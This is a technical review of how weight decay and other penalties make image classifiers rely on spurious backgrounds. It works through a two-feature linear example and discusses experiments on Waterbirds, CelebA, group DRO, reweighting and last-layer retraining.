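Zhang and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on very diverse data keep irrelevant features but store them in separate directions, where a linear classifier can ignore them. Their preliminary evidence comes from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A linear classifier identified an image's style from the features of a CLIP ResNet-50 with an error of 0.19%, compared with 1.02% for a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on PACS. Although style was easier to decode from CLIP's features, CLIP was more accurate at classifying objects in sketches (85.7% against 76.5%), which were left out of the PACS training data for both object classifiers.

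### Penalising scores instead of weights

If the irrelevant variation does lie in separate directions, the final layer still has to ignore it. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyse a penalty on the classifier's scores, or logits, instead of its weights. For a two-class linear classifier with score z, a simple version minimises

(1 − c) · usual loss + c · z²

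where c sets the strength of the penalty. The usual loss keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified images grow, but this one has its minimum at a finite score, so training gathers the scores around that value.

Beck and colleagues model each input as a class signal in one direction, noise in the same direction, and noise perpendicular to it. The perpendicular noise resembles an irrelevant background. They prove that its scale doesn't affect the best attainable accuracy, provided the inputs have fewer dimensions than there are training images. If this noise becomes ten times as large, dividing the weights on it by ten gives the same scores. Since the loss depends only on the scores, the new weights are optimal if the old ones were.

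The argument fails for an L2 penalty, which depends on the length of the weights. Dividing some weights by ten lowers the penalty, which changes the best compromise between penalty and loss. Accuracy under weight decay can therefore depend on the scale of the noise. However, Beck and colleagues' experiments compare the score penalty with no penalty, not with weight decay.

One experiment trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen ResNet-18, after stretching the part of those features at right angles to the differences between class means. Accuracy fell substantially without a penalty and much less with the score penalty. The large drop probably also occurs with weak weight decay when a linear classifier can separate the training classes. In that case, gradient descent without a penalty tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and so does training with an L2 penalty as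 the penalty gets weaker.

The theorem covers noise that has the same scale in training and at test. The optimal weights depend on that scale, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a classifier trained on plain backgrounds and tested on busy ones.

### Unfamiliar variation under an L2 penalty

In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) examined how unfamiliar variation affects the features of a network trained with an L2 penalty. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise eight types of blood cell, then applied 11 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy averaged 97.8% on clean images and 57.9% on distorted ones.

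The network represents each image as 512 numbers before its final layer. Kirti and Zylberberg measured how the distortions changed these numbers and found that 61% of the variance of the changes lay in the directions that carry class information. With eight classes, at most eight of the 512 directions are of this kind. The distortions therefore mostly altered the features that the final layer uses, so that layer could not ignore the distortions.

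Adding a penalty that discourages variation within a class along these directions reduced their share of the disturbance to 16% and raised accuracy on distorted images to 61.0%. Most of the disturbance now lay elsewhere, which made it possible to estimate its ten main directions on separate validation images and delete them. This deletion raised accuracy from 60.9% to 69.3%, but it made the network with only the L2 penalty worse.

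Blur affects the cell as well as its surroundings, so the blood-cell experiment does not test background shift. The L2 penalty was also very weak (λ = 0.000001), and there was no blood-cell network without it for comparison. Kirti and Zylberberd did make that comparison on CIFAR-100, training networks on images with mild changes in colour and brightness and testing them on images with strong changes. The networks without any penalty lost the most accuracy, so L2 may have helped somewhat, but there were only three networks per condition.

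## Why a penalty can keep a background that predicts the label

In a linear classifier, weight on a background unrelated to the label increases the penalty without reducing the loss on average, so the penalty tends to shrink that weight. When the background predicts the label, a penalty can instead move weight from the object to the background.

### Why cheap features have an advantage

The penalty depends only on the weights, and the loss depends only on how well the scores fit the training labels, so neither contains information about causes. If 95% of waterbirds in the training images are on water, responding to water reduces the loss, even if water has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. Whether training keeps a feature depends on how much the feature reduces the loss and how much weight it needs to do so.

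Features that vary more need less weight for the same effect on the score, so they add less to the penalty, especially under L2. Increasing the penalty strength λ makes the penalty matter more relative to the loss, so the optimal model relies more on features that need little weight, even if they predict the label slightly less well.

The bird's shape always predicts the label correctly and the background is sometimes wrong, so relying on the shape gives a lower loss. This difference can decide which feature the classifier uses when there is no penalty. But the shape requires more weight than the background, so under a penalty, the lower loss on the few exceptions has to outweigh the added penalty.

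### An example with two features

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The core feature c equals y. The background feature is b = B·z, where z is +1 for water and −1 for land and agrees with y in 95% of the training images. The correlation between z and y is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The amplitude B measures how strongly the background varies compared with the core feature. The classifier computes

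s = w₁c + w₂b

and we minimise half the average of (y − s)² plus the penalty, with unlimited training data.

The core feature contributes w₁ to the size of the score and the background contributes Bw₂. They add up when the background matches the bird. In the other 5% of images they have opposite signs, so the classifier is right only if w₁ is larger than Bw₂.

Without a penalty, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 give a loss of zero, and no other weights do. With an L2 penalty, setting both slopes to zero gives

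(1 + λ)w₁ + 0.9B·w₂ = 1

0.9B·w₁ + (B² + λ)w₂ = 0.9B

and the solution is

core contribution = (0.19B² + λ)/D

background contribution = 0.9B²λ/D

where D = (1 + λ)(B² + λ) − 0.81B². The table gives the contributions for a strong background (B = 3) and for one that varies as much as the core feature (B = 1). The columns headed "Exception" give the score of a waterbird on land, rounded after subtraction. A negative score means that the classifier calls it a landbird.

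| Penalty | Core, B = 3 | Background, B = 3 | Exception, B = 3 | Core, B = 1 | Background, B = 1 | Exception, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L2, λ = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| L2, λ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.64 | −0.42 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| L1, λ = 0.3 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The L2 penalty shrinks the core weight below 1, which leaves part of the label unexplained. The background correlates with that part, so weight on the background reduces the loss. With B = 3, a background weight of only 0.1 contributes 0.3.

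The exceptions are misclassified when the background contribution exceeds the core contribution, which the formulas give as λ(0.9B² − 1) > 0.19B². For B = 3, this happens once λ is above about 0.24. As λ increases further, the ratio of background to core contribution approaches 0.9B², or 8.1. For B = 1, the ratio never exceeds 0.9, so the exceptions are still classified correctly, though the margin can be small.

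With B = 3, the L1 penalty removes the core feature. If only the background has weight, the best value is w₂ = (2.7 − 0.3)/9, which gives a contribution of 0.8. The average product of c with the remaining error is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. This is below λ = 0.3, so the core weight stays at zero. The resulting sparse classifier is right on the 95% of training images whose background matches the label and wrong on the other 5%. With B = 1, the same penalty keeps the core feature and removes the background.

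### When L1 removes the background

To find the dividing line, suppose that L1 has kept only the core feature. Soft-thresholding gives it a weight of 1 − λ, so the remaining error is λy. The average product of this error with the background is λ · 0.9B, and L1 holds the background weight at zero if this is at most λ. The λ cancels, which leaves

0.9B ≤ 1

or, for a general correlation, B times the correlation at most 1. In the example, L1 removes the background if B is at most 1.11.

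Because λ has dropped out, a researcher cannot make the background contribution exactly zero by tuning the penalty strength. With B = 3, reducing λ to 0.01 shrinks the contribution to 0.03, but any positive λ leaves some weight on the background unless it sets all the classifier's weights to zero. Under L2, the background contribution is positive for every λ above zero, whatever B is.

Statisticians know the general rule as the irrepresentable condition. For a linear model whose true weights β are non-zero only on a set S of inputs, *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) gives it as

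‖Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)‖∞ < 1

Σ₁₁ is the covariance matrix of the inputs in S, Σ₂₁ contains the covariances of the other inputs with those in S, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. In the example, Σ₂₁ is 0.9B and the other two factors are 1. According to *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008), even with growing amounts of data, the lasso can identify the right set of inputs only if this condition holds, and strong correlations easily violate it.

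Rescaling every input to the same variance sets B to 1. No correlation exceeds 1, so L1 need not give the background any weight when a single core feature predicts the label perfectly. With several core features, L1 can still use the background. Suppose the label depends positively on two uncorrelated core features, and the background has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The left-hand side is then 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds 1, so L1 gives the background some weight.

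A background can also incur a small L2 penalty because it covers a large area. Suppose nine image patches each supply a copy of z with amplitude 1. L2 spreads weight evenly over identical inputs, so for a total contribution W the squared weights add up to W²/9, the same as for a single background feature with B = 3. Spreading the weight does not lower an L1 penalty, so the nine copies incur the same penalty as one feature with B = 1, and L1 removes them all. L1 therefore has an advantage over L2 when the background is merely repeated, but not when each input varies strongly.

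In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use "availability" to mean how easily a model can extract a feature, as distinct from how well the feature predicts the label. They count both repetition and amplitude as sources of availability. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label with 90% reliability. The network relied more on the larger shape. When the larger shape had four times the availability, the network favoured it even if it was less reliable. They did not vary a penalty, so the experiment supports the idea that a larger area makes a feature easier to extract, but not the claim that a penalty strengthens the preference.

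### Learned spurious correlation in ridge regression

Real images have thousands of inputs, and training sets are finite. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses L2-penalised (ridge) regression under these conditions. In its model, half of the inputs describe the object and half describe the background. The label is a weighted sum of the object inputs plus random noise, and the background inputs correlate with the object inputs.

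Their measure of learned spurious correlation, C, uses images in which the original object has been replaced with one from an unrelated image. C is the covariance between the model's output on these recombined images and the label of the image that supplied the background. If the output doesn't depend on the background, C is zero. A large C guarantees errors under background shift. If the outputs and the true labels both have mean zero and variance one, the average squared error on the recombined images is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), or 0.27 for C = 0.5.

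In the two-feature example, C is 0.9 times the background contribution. With B = 3, C rises from 0 without a penalty to 0.27 at λ = 0.1 and 0.57 at λ = 1, peaks near λ = 1.3, and falls to 0.36 at λ = 10. By then the penalty is shrinking every output, so the fall in C doesn't improve the classifier. At λ = 10, the core feature contributes 0.06 and the background 0.40, so the classifier still gets every exception wrong.

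Bombari and Mondelli prove a similar result for many inputs. Without a penalty, and with enough images to determine all the weights, C is zero on average over the label noise. If the object inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, C then grows with λ at least up to some threshold. The threshold was about 1 in their simulations with normally distributed inputs, and about 10 on a version of MNIST with coloured zeros and ones. A limited training set also makes the penalty act as if λ were larger, by a factor of up to 1.67 with 800 inputs and 2,000 images.

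They then compare C with the ordinary test loss, measured on images with the same link between object and background as in training. In the two-feature example, this loss is lowest without a penalty. But with noisy labels and limited data, a small penalty reduces it, because the weights fit less of the noise. The same penalty also shrinks the useful weights on the object, and the background partly makes up for this shrinkage. This helps as long as boats in the test images also tend to be on water.

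Bombari and Mondelli prove, for linear models only, that with enough training images the test loss is already rising again by the time λ reaches the threshold for C. The value of λ with the lowest ordinary test loss therefore lies where C is positive and still increasing. Someone who tunes λ on validation images with the same mix of labels and backgrounds as the training set will choose a model that relies on the background, and a somewhat smaller λ would reduce that reliance.

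To test the role of simple backgrounds, they trained ridge regression on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, treating the central 22 by 22 pixels as the object and the rest of the 32 by 32 image as the background. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the background, so that less of its variation lay in one dominant direction, such as overall blueness. With λ fixed at 1, C and the loss on recombined images were higher, and the ordinary test loss was lower, when the dominant direction accounted for more of the variation.

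This result agrees with the theory, but adding noise also makes the background less informative about the label, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity. The split is also crude, because water can appear inside the central square and parts of a boat can fall outside it.

### Hidden penalties in wide networks

When Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer ReLU networks on the coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, C stayed clearly above zero even with almost no penalty. Switching the penalty off may therefore not solve the problem in these networks, even though the linear results suggest it would.

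They explain this with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while only the output weights change. If the network has many more units than training images, they prove that its predictions are nearly those of ridge regression on the original inputs, with a penalty strength of

(2d/n) · r + (2d/(μ²p)) · λ

where 2d is the number of inputs, n the number of images and p the number of units. The number μ measures the linear part of the activation function, and r compares its non-linear part with its linear part. The first term remains when λ is zero. The non-linear part of the units behaves like irrelevant inputs, which, as D'Amario and colleagues showed, act as an L2 penalty of their own.

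In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 images, a tanh activation produced a hidden penalty of about 0.05, and C was positive at λ = 0. A more nearly linear one produced a hidden penalty of about 0.005, and C was close to zero. This is good evidence for the mechanism in random-features models. Ordinary networks also train their first layer, so the formula may not apply to them.

### Memorising the exceptions

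Penalties could also make a network rely less on the background. A network with more weights than training images can rely on the background and memorise the images where it predicts the wrong label. For example, it can recognise a particular duck in a forest by an unusual pattern of leaves. This reduces the training loss on those images without teaching the network anything about ducks. Memorising takes additional weight, so a penalty discourages it.

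Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analyse a linear classifier with a core input (the bird), a less noisy spurious input (the background) and many noise inputs. A classifier that uses the background has to memorise only the images in which the background is wrong, while one that uses the bird has to memorise every image in which noise obscures the bird. The squared weights grow with the number of images memorised. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the signal, using the bird means memorising at least 16% of all images, compared with 5% for the background if it is wrong in one image out of 20. Among the classifiers that fit every training image, the one with the smallest weights therefore uses the background.

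A weak penalty favours this solution because it selects the smallest weights that fit every training image. Under a strong penalty, the weights needed for memorising add more to the penalty than they take off the loss, so the classifier no longer fits every image. What replaces memorisation depends on how much the exceptions count in the loss. Failing to fit them raises the loss only a little in ordinary training, where they make up 5% of it, but a lot if each combination of bird and background has equal total weight in the loss.

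In the two-feature example, giving the four groups equal weight reduces the correlation between background and label to zero. The L2 solution is then w₁ = 1/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0, so even a strong penalty no longer moves weight to the background. This fits the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that strong L2 penalties improved worst-group accuracy in large models trained with such reweighting, but not in those trained on the plain average loss.

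An experiment by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, shows both effects of a penalty. Their data resemble the two-feature example, with B = 10, a background that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and several hundred noise inputs. They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the background agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Without a penalty, the classifier got every training example right but less than 40% of the test data, although using the core feature alone would have given 100% accuracy.

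Without a penalty, gradient descent on this loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary is defined by the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the construction from Puli and colleagues' proof, with 10 exceptions, 1,000 noise inputs and B = 10, a classifier based on background and noise needs a weight vector with a squared length of only about 0.05, ignoring chance overlaps between the noise inputs, while one that uses only the core feature needs a squared length of 1.

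In a version with 800 inputs, adding weight decay with λ = 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50% and reduced the loss on the exceptions. Smaller values made little difference, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no penalty, so the benefit of less memorisation was small and limited to a narrow range of λ. Puli and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty makes the classifier rely on the background because the core feature needs more weight.

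Puli and colleagues had more success with losses that increase again when a score becomes too large, much like the score penalty of Beck and colleagues. These losses favour equal scores for all images, which only the core feature can provide. With these losses, the linear classifier reached 100% test accuracy.

### Where the example differs from a deep network

The two-feature example uses the squared error, which also favours equal scores, and this is why it relies on the core feature alone when there is no penalty. That result depends on the core feature being free of noise. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study a linear network trained with the squared error on images that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water. If each cluster has its own direction of length 1 in the input space, at right angles to the others, the weight in the direction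 of a cluster has the size

π/(σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the images and σ² is the variance within clusters. The variance plays the same part as λ. With no variance, common and rare clusters get equal weights. With σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the images gets 0.83 and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. Real photographs of waterbirds on water differ a great deal, so a network may favour the common combinations without any penalty and even if its loss limits the scores.

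The core feature also has to be as easy to compute as the background. In the example, each is a single input. In a photograph, average colour may be enough to detect water, while detecting the shape of a bill takes several layers of filters. Hermann and colleagues found that fully connected networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased towards the more available feature than linear ones, and that adding layers increased this bias. Weight alone therefore doesn't determine which feature a deep network relies on.

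The example also gives each feature one weight and a fixed amplitude. A deep network can amplify the bill feature in one layer and give it a small weight in the next, so B changes during training. Multiplying weights across successive layers can also make weight decay act like a group lasso, so the L2 rows of the table may not describe weight decay in a ResNet.

The values of λ in the table have no direct counterpart in practice, because the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the features, which a deep network learns. In the example, the usual λ = 0.0001 would leave a negligible background contribution of about 0.0005 for B = 3. But if both features were a hundredth as large, the same λ would act like λ = 1 in the table and reverse the classifier's answer on every exception.

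## Weight decay tested under background shift

In the two-feature example, an L2 penalty moved weight from the bird to the background, and the amount depended on λ and on how much the exceptions counted in the loss. Since 2019, researchers have varied both in experiments on real photographs, with results that seem to conflict. The same strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ERM and raised it under group DRO, while a later study found that networks trained without weight decay had some of the best features.

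### How group DRO works

ERM minimises the average loss over all training images, so the few waterbirds on land have little influence. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

and a penalty can be added as usual. Training requires a group label for every image, here the kind of bird and the kind of background, but the finished network needs only the image.

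Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 algorithm keeps a weight q for each group, with the weights summing to 1. Each step draws images from one group, multiplies that group's q by e^(η·loss), rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and then updates the network with a gradient step proportional to that group's q. Suppose η is 0.1 and the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other three groups. If these losses stayed the same for 20 draws from each group, the weight for waterbirds on land would grow from 0.25 to 0.94. In practice, their loss falls as the network trains, and the weight shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss.

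In the two-feature example, any weight on the background makes the loss larger on the exceptions than on the other images. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two losses, so it leaves the background weight at zero for every λ.

A large network can escape this pressure by fitting every training image. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, including the worst one, so a network trained with ERM also minimises the group DRO objective. It may do so by using the background and memorising the exceptions.

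### The same penalty under two objectives

Sagawa and colleagues tested weight decay on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA label is blond or dark hair, and the spurious feature is the person's gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The groups have the same structure as in Waterbirds, although gender is not a background.

The experiments compared three settings, all starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The standard setting used an L2 penalty of λ = 0.0001 and trained for 300 passes through Waterbirds or 50 through CelebA. The second used a much stronger penalty, with λ = 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The third, early stopping, kept the standard λ but stopped after one pass. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

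| Dataset and setting | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

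In the standard setting, both methods classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. The strong penalty forced the networks to get some training images wrong, and the objective determined which ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst training group fell to 35.7% under ERM but only to 97.5% under group DRO. The ERM network's average test accuracy was 95.7%, barely above the 95% that a rule using only the background would reach.

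Under both objectives, the stronger penalty did bring test accuracy closer to training accuracy. Under ERM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 100% in training and 60.0% at test with the standard penalty, and 35.7% in training and 21.3% at test with the strong one. A smaller gap helps only if the network does well on the rare group in training, which ERM does little to encourage.

Early stopping worked about as well as the strong penalty for group DRO, but for ERM it did even worse than the penalty. The benefit to group DRO therefore does not seem to depend specifically on small weights. Early stopping and the strong penalty both prevent the network from fitting every training image, which leaves a substantial loss on the worst group for group DRO to reduce.

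The Waterbirds result fits this account less well. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two objectives as performing similarly in the standard setting. That is true on CelebA, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points more accurate in the worst group. Final training losses were close to zero under both objectives, so the difference probably arose earlier in training, while the groups still had different losses.

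ERM still did much worse than group DRO when λ was tuned, so too large a λ probably wasn't the only reason it did badly. Sagawa and colleagues tried three values of λ for each dataset, from 0.0001 up to the strong setting, and chose λ and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. ERM then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. This tuning improved ERM by only 4 to 7 points over the standard setting. The search did not include λ = 0, so it doesn't show whether a little decay is better than none.

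Even with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell more from training to test in the rare groups. On Waterbirds, it fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is its number of training images. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training focuses more on the waterbirds. Choosing C on validation data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about 3 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

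Group DRO does not need exact group labels. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups.

However, stronger L2 penalties gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy for BERT, a language model that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned to compare pairs of sentences. Early stopping combined with group DRO did help.

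### Reweighting and the size of the network

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues studied reweighting, a simpler way than group DRO to make the exceptions count more. It divides each image's loss by its group's share of the training set, so a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

Multiplying a loss by 62 makes no difference once the loss is practically zero. In a linear classifier that can fit every training image, training approaches the same widest-margin boundary as the L2 penalty goes to zero, with or without reweighting. A substantial penalty keeps the losses well above zero, so the factor of 62 still affects training.

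They first varied the size of the models with little or no penalty. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet with λ = 0.0001 and made its layers up to 96 times as wide as in the narrowest version. On Waterbirds, they froze a pretrained ResNet-18, passed its features through up to 10,000 random ReLU units, and trained only an unpenalized linear classifier on top. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. "Large" means large enough to fit all the training images.

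| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4 | Below 40 | Below 50 |
| Waterbirds | 73.4 | At most 57.6 | About 56 |

With reweighting, the narrowest model did best on CelebA, and a model with only 90 random units did best on Waterbirds. These models could not memorise the exceptions, so they had to rely on features that worked for all groups. Making the models larger raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the large reweighted models barely outperformed ERM, as one would expect if reweighting stops mattering when the losses approach zero.

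Sagawa and colleagues then used a strong L2 penalty (λ = 0.1), which clearly improved worst-group accuracy in the large reweighted models on both datasets. Under ERM, the results were as poor as before or worse. Small models hardly changed, since they already could not fit all the training images.

The penalty did not always stop larger models from doing worse. At λ = 0.1, a small reweighted model was still the best on CelebA, but larger models now seemed to do better on Waterbirds, at least up to 10,000 units. Sagawa and colleagues also varied λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 for this largest Waterbirds model. ERM had poor worst-group accuracy at every value. Reweighting had its best worst-group accuracy with a penalty strong enough to leave some training errors, although average accuracy was highest with almost no penalty.

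Discarding images to balance the groups made the penalty largely unnecessary. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Large models trained on these balanced sets had good worst-group accuracy at most values of λ. On CelebA, a large model trained this way with the usual weak penalty reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, about 10 points more than the best reweighted model, with about the same average accuracy.

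This comparison suggests that the model moves away from the spurious feature because the groups are balanced. A large model needs a penalty for reweighting to have this effect, but it doesn't need one when the training set itself is balanced. A simulation supports this. Larger reweighted models did worse on the worst group when 90% of the examples followed the spurious correlation, but better when 50% did.

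The Waterbirds models in this study used frozen features, so the penalty and the reweighting could only change how the classifier weighted those features. This makes the models a limited guide to deep networks.

### Separating the features from their weights

A network may misclassify a duck in a forest for two reasons. Its last layers may have no channel that distinguishes ducks from landbirds, or they may have such channels but the final linear layer gives more weight to the forest. Last-layer retraining can tell these cases apart. Izmailov and colleagues used it in 2022 to study the features learned under several training methods and penalty strengths.

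To refit the final layer, they draw the same number of images from each group in a separate set and fit an L1-penalized logistic regression to the frozen network's features. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced draw contains at most 532 images. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights to make the result more stable.

Worst-group accuracy before retraining depends on both the features and the linear layer's weights. After retraining, it depends mainly on the features, because the new weights are learned from data in which the background is unrelated to the label. A low score after retraining would be harder to interpret than a high one, because the features might still contain information about the label that a linear layer cannot use, or cannot learn to use from a few hundred images.

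Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM at seven weight decay strengths λ from 0 to 0.01. On CelebA, the network without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best one, but the highest afterwards. On Waterbirds, the network without decay also did relatively badly before retraining and was close to the best afterwards. Training without decay was also competitive on chest X-rays, where the spurious feature is a drain that doctors insert to treat the disease.

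Five points is a modest effect. Repeated ERM runs on CelebA in the same study had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and Sagawa and colleagues estimated a sampling error of 3.7 points for their own ERM figure. But the reversal after retraining matters more than the exact size of the effect. If decay had helped by producing better hair features, its advantage should have remained when all the networks received a new final layer.

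Satellite images were the exception, as some decay helped even after retraining. In this dataset, a network has to recognise 62 types of land use, and the groups are five regions of the world. Africa and Oceania each contribute only about 2% of the training images. The aim is to do well in regions with few training images, not to ignore the region as a network should ignore the background in Waterbirds. The test images are also more recent than the training images. Satellite images look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so the network has to learn more of its features during fine-tuning, and decay may therefore affect them more.

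Izmailov and colleagues conclude that decay mainly helps the last layer rely less on the spurious feature, without improving the features themselves. Their evidence supports this for pretrained networks and mild decay. They also tested much stronger decay on BERT, using sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature. Raising the decay from 0 to 3 lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 66.0% after the last layer was retrained. When the last layer was retrained to detect the negation words instead, the same increase in decay raised worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 94.4%. Strong decay under ERM can therefore damage the core features and make the spurious one easier to read. It is unclear whether this would happen in an image network, because BERT has a different architecture and they trained it with a different optimiser.

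### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in how the final layer gets its weights. Under group DRO or reweighting, a strong penalty keeps the training losses above zero, so the exceptions continue to influence those weights. Last-layer retraining fits the weights directly on balanced data, so it doesn't need the penalty or early stopping that group DRO and reweighting require. Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, presumably because those networks' final layers were already nearly as good as the features allowed.

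The two results for ERM are harder to reconcile. In Izmailov and colleagues' study, some decay was better than none before retraining, whereas the strong penalty in the 2019 experiments reduced worst-group accuracy. The values of λ differ greatly, from at most 0.01 in the first study to as much as 1.0 in the 2019 experiments. A small penalty may reduce memorisation of exceptions, while a large one may prevent the network from fitting them and leave it relying on the background, as seems to have happened in the linear experiment by Puli and colleagues. This explanation is plausible but not established, because no image experiment described here covers the full range from zero to strong decay with all other settings fixed.

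### Weight decay combined with masks

Another group of methods trains the network with explicit information about where the background is. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) studies training with masks that mark the irrelevant pixels in each training image. The training loss includes a penalty on how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in those pixels.

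In the original version of this method, known as "right for the right reasons", the full objective is

loss + c · (squared gradient of the output at the marked pixels) + L2 penalty on the weights

The mask term measures the gradient only at the training images. In a network with large weights, the gradient can change sharply within a short distance, so a small gradient at a training image does not guarantee that the output stays the same when the background changes. An L2 penalty makes the function smoother, so the mask term works over a larger range. Ghitu and colleagues report that earlier work found the method needs a strong weight penalty, and they argue that this penalty also interferes with learning the core features.

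The datasets included two artificial ones, DecoyMNIST and DecoyDERM. DecoyMNIST adds a small grey patch to a random corner of each handwritten digit, and DecoyDERM adds a coloured patch to photographs of skin lesions. In both, the patch matches the label perfectly in training but is unrelated to it at test time. With ERM and no penalty, worst-group accuracy was 22.4% on DecoyMNIST and 48.4% on DecoyDERM. With "right for the right reasons", worst-group accuracy was 85.4% and 68.3%, respectively.

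One of Ghitu and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on whether the masks account for the whole improvement. They reduced the share of training images that had masks while keeping every other setting, including weight decay, at its best value. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed in any of the methods that used weight decay. They suggest that weight decay may be the setting that most affects robustness in many earlier methods, or at least that these methods need it.

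They then reduced the weight decay on DecoyMNIST in proportion to the number of masks, and the worst-group accuracy of the older methods now fell quickly. The first experiment suggests that this drop came more from the loss of weight decay than from having fewer masks. Taken alone, the second experiment would have suggested that the older methods need many masks, because it changed both at once.

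ERM with the same weight decay as the mask-based method would be a fairer baseline than plain ERM. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the rise from 22.4% to 85.4% came from the masks. The first experiment does not rule out a benefit from the masks, because a few masks combined with decay might be enough to train the network to ignore the patch.

Ghitu and colleagues propose a new method that gives clearer evidence for masks. It trains the network to reduce an upper bound on how much the gradient at the marked pixels can vary when those pixels change within a fixed range. Without any weight decay, it lost its worst-group accuracy on DecoyMNIST only when no images had masks. With all the masks, it reached 94.7% on DecoyMNIST and 78.1% on DecoyDERM.

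If weight decay does help on DecoyMNIST, this seems to contradict the finding that a strong penalty harms ERM on Waterbirds. The difference may come from how large the weights must be to use each spurious feature. The DecoyMNIST patch is small, appears in any of four corners, and has to separate ten digits by its shade. A network probably needs large weights to turn slight differences in grey into ten different answers. Water fills much of a Waterbirds image and only has to separate two classes, so a small weight may be enough. By the argument from the two-feature example, a penalty would then favour the digit on DecoyMNIST and the water on Waterbirds. Ghitu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

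### What else changes with the penalty

In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues lowered the learning rate whenever they raised λ, because strong penalties interact with batch normalisation and made training unstable at higher rates. On Waterbirds, they raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 and lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001. Decay shrinks each weight per step by a fraction equal to the product of the two, so this fraction rose only 100-fold while λ rose 10,000-fold. The steps that reduce the loss also became 100 times smaller for the same gradient. Because λ and the learning rate changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

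The same product shows that "standard weight decay" on Waterbirds is close to none. With the batch size and momentum used, a weight that had no effect on the loss would shrink by only one or two per cent over the 300 passes.

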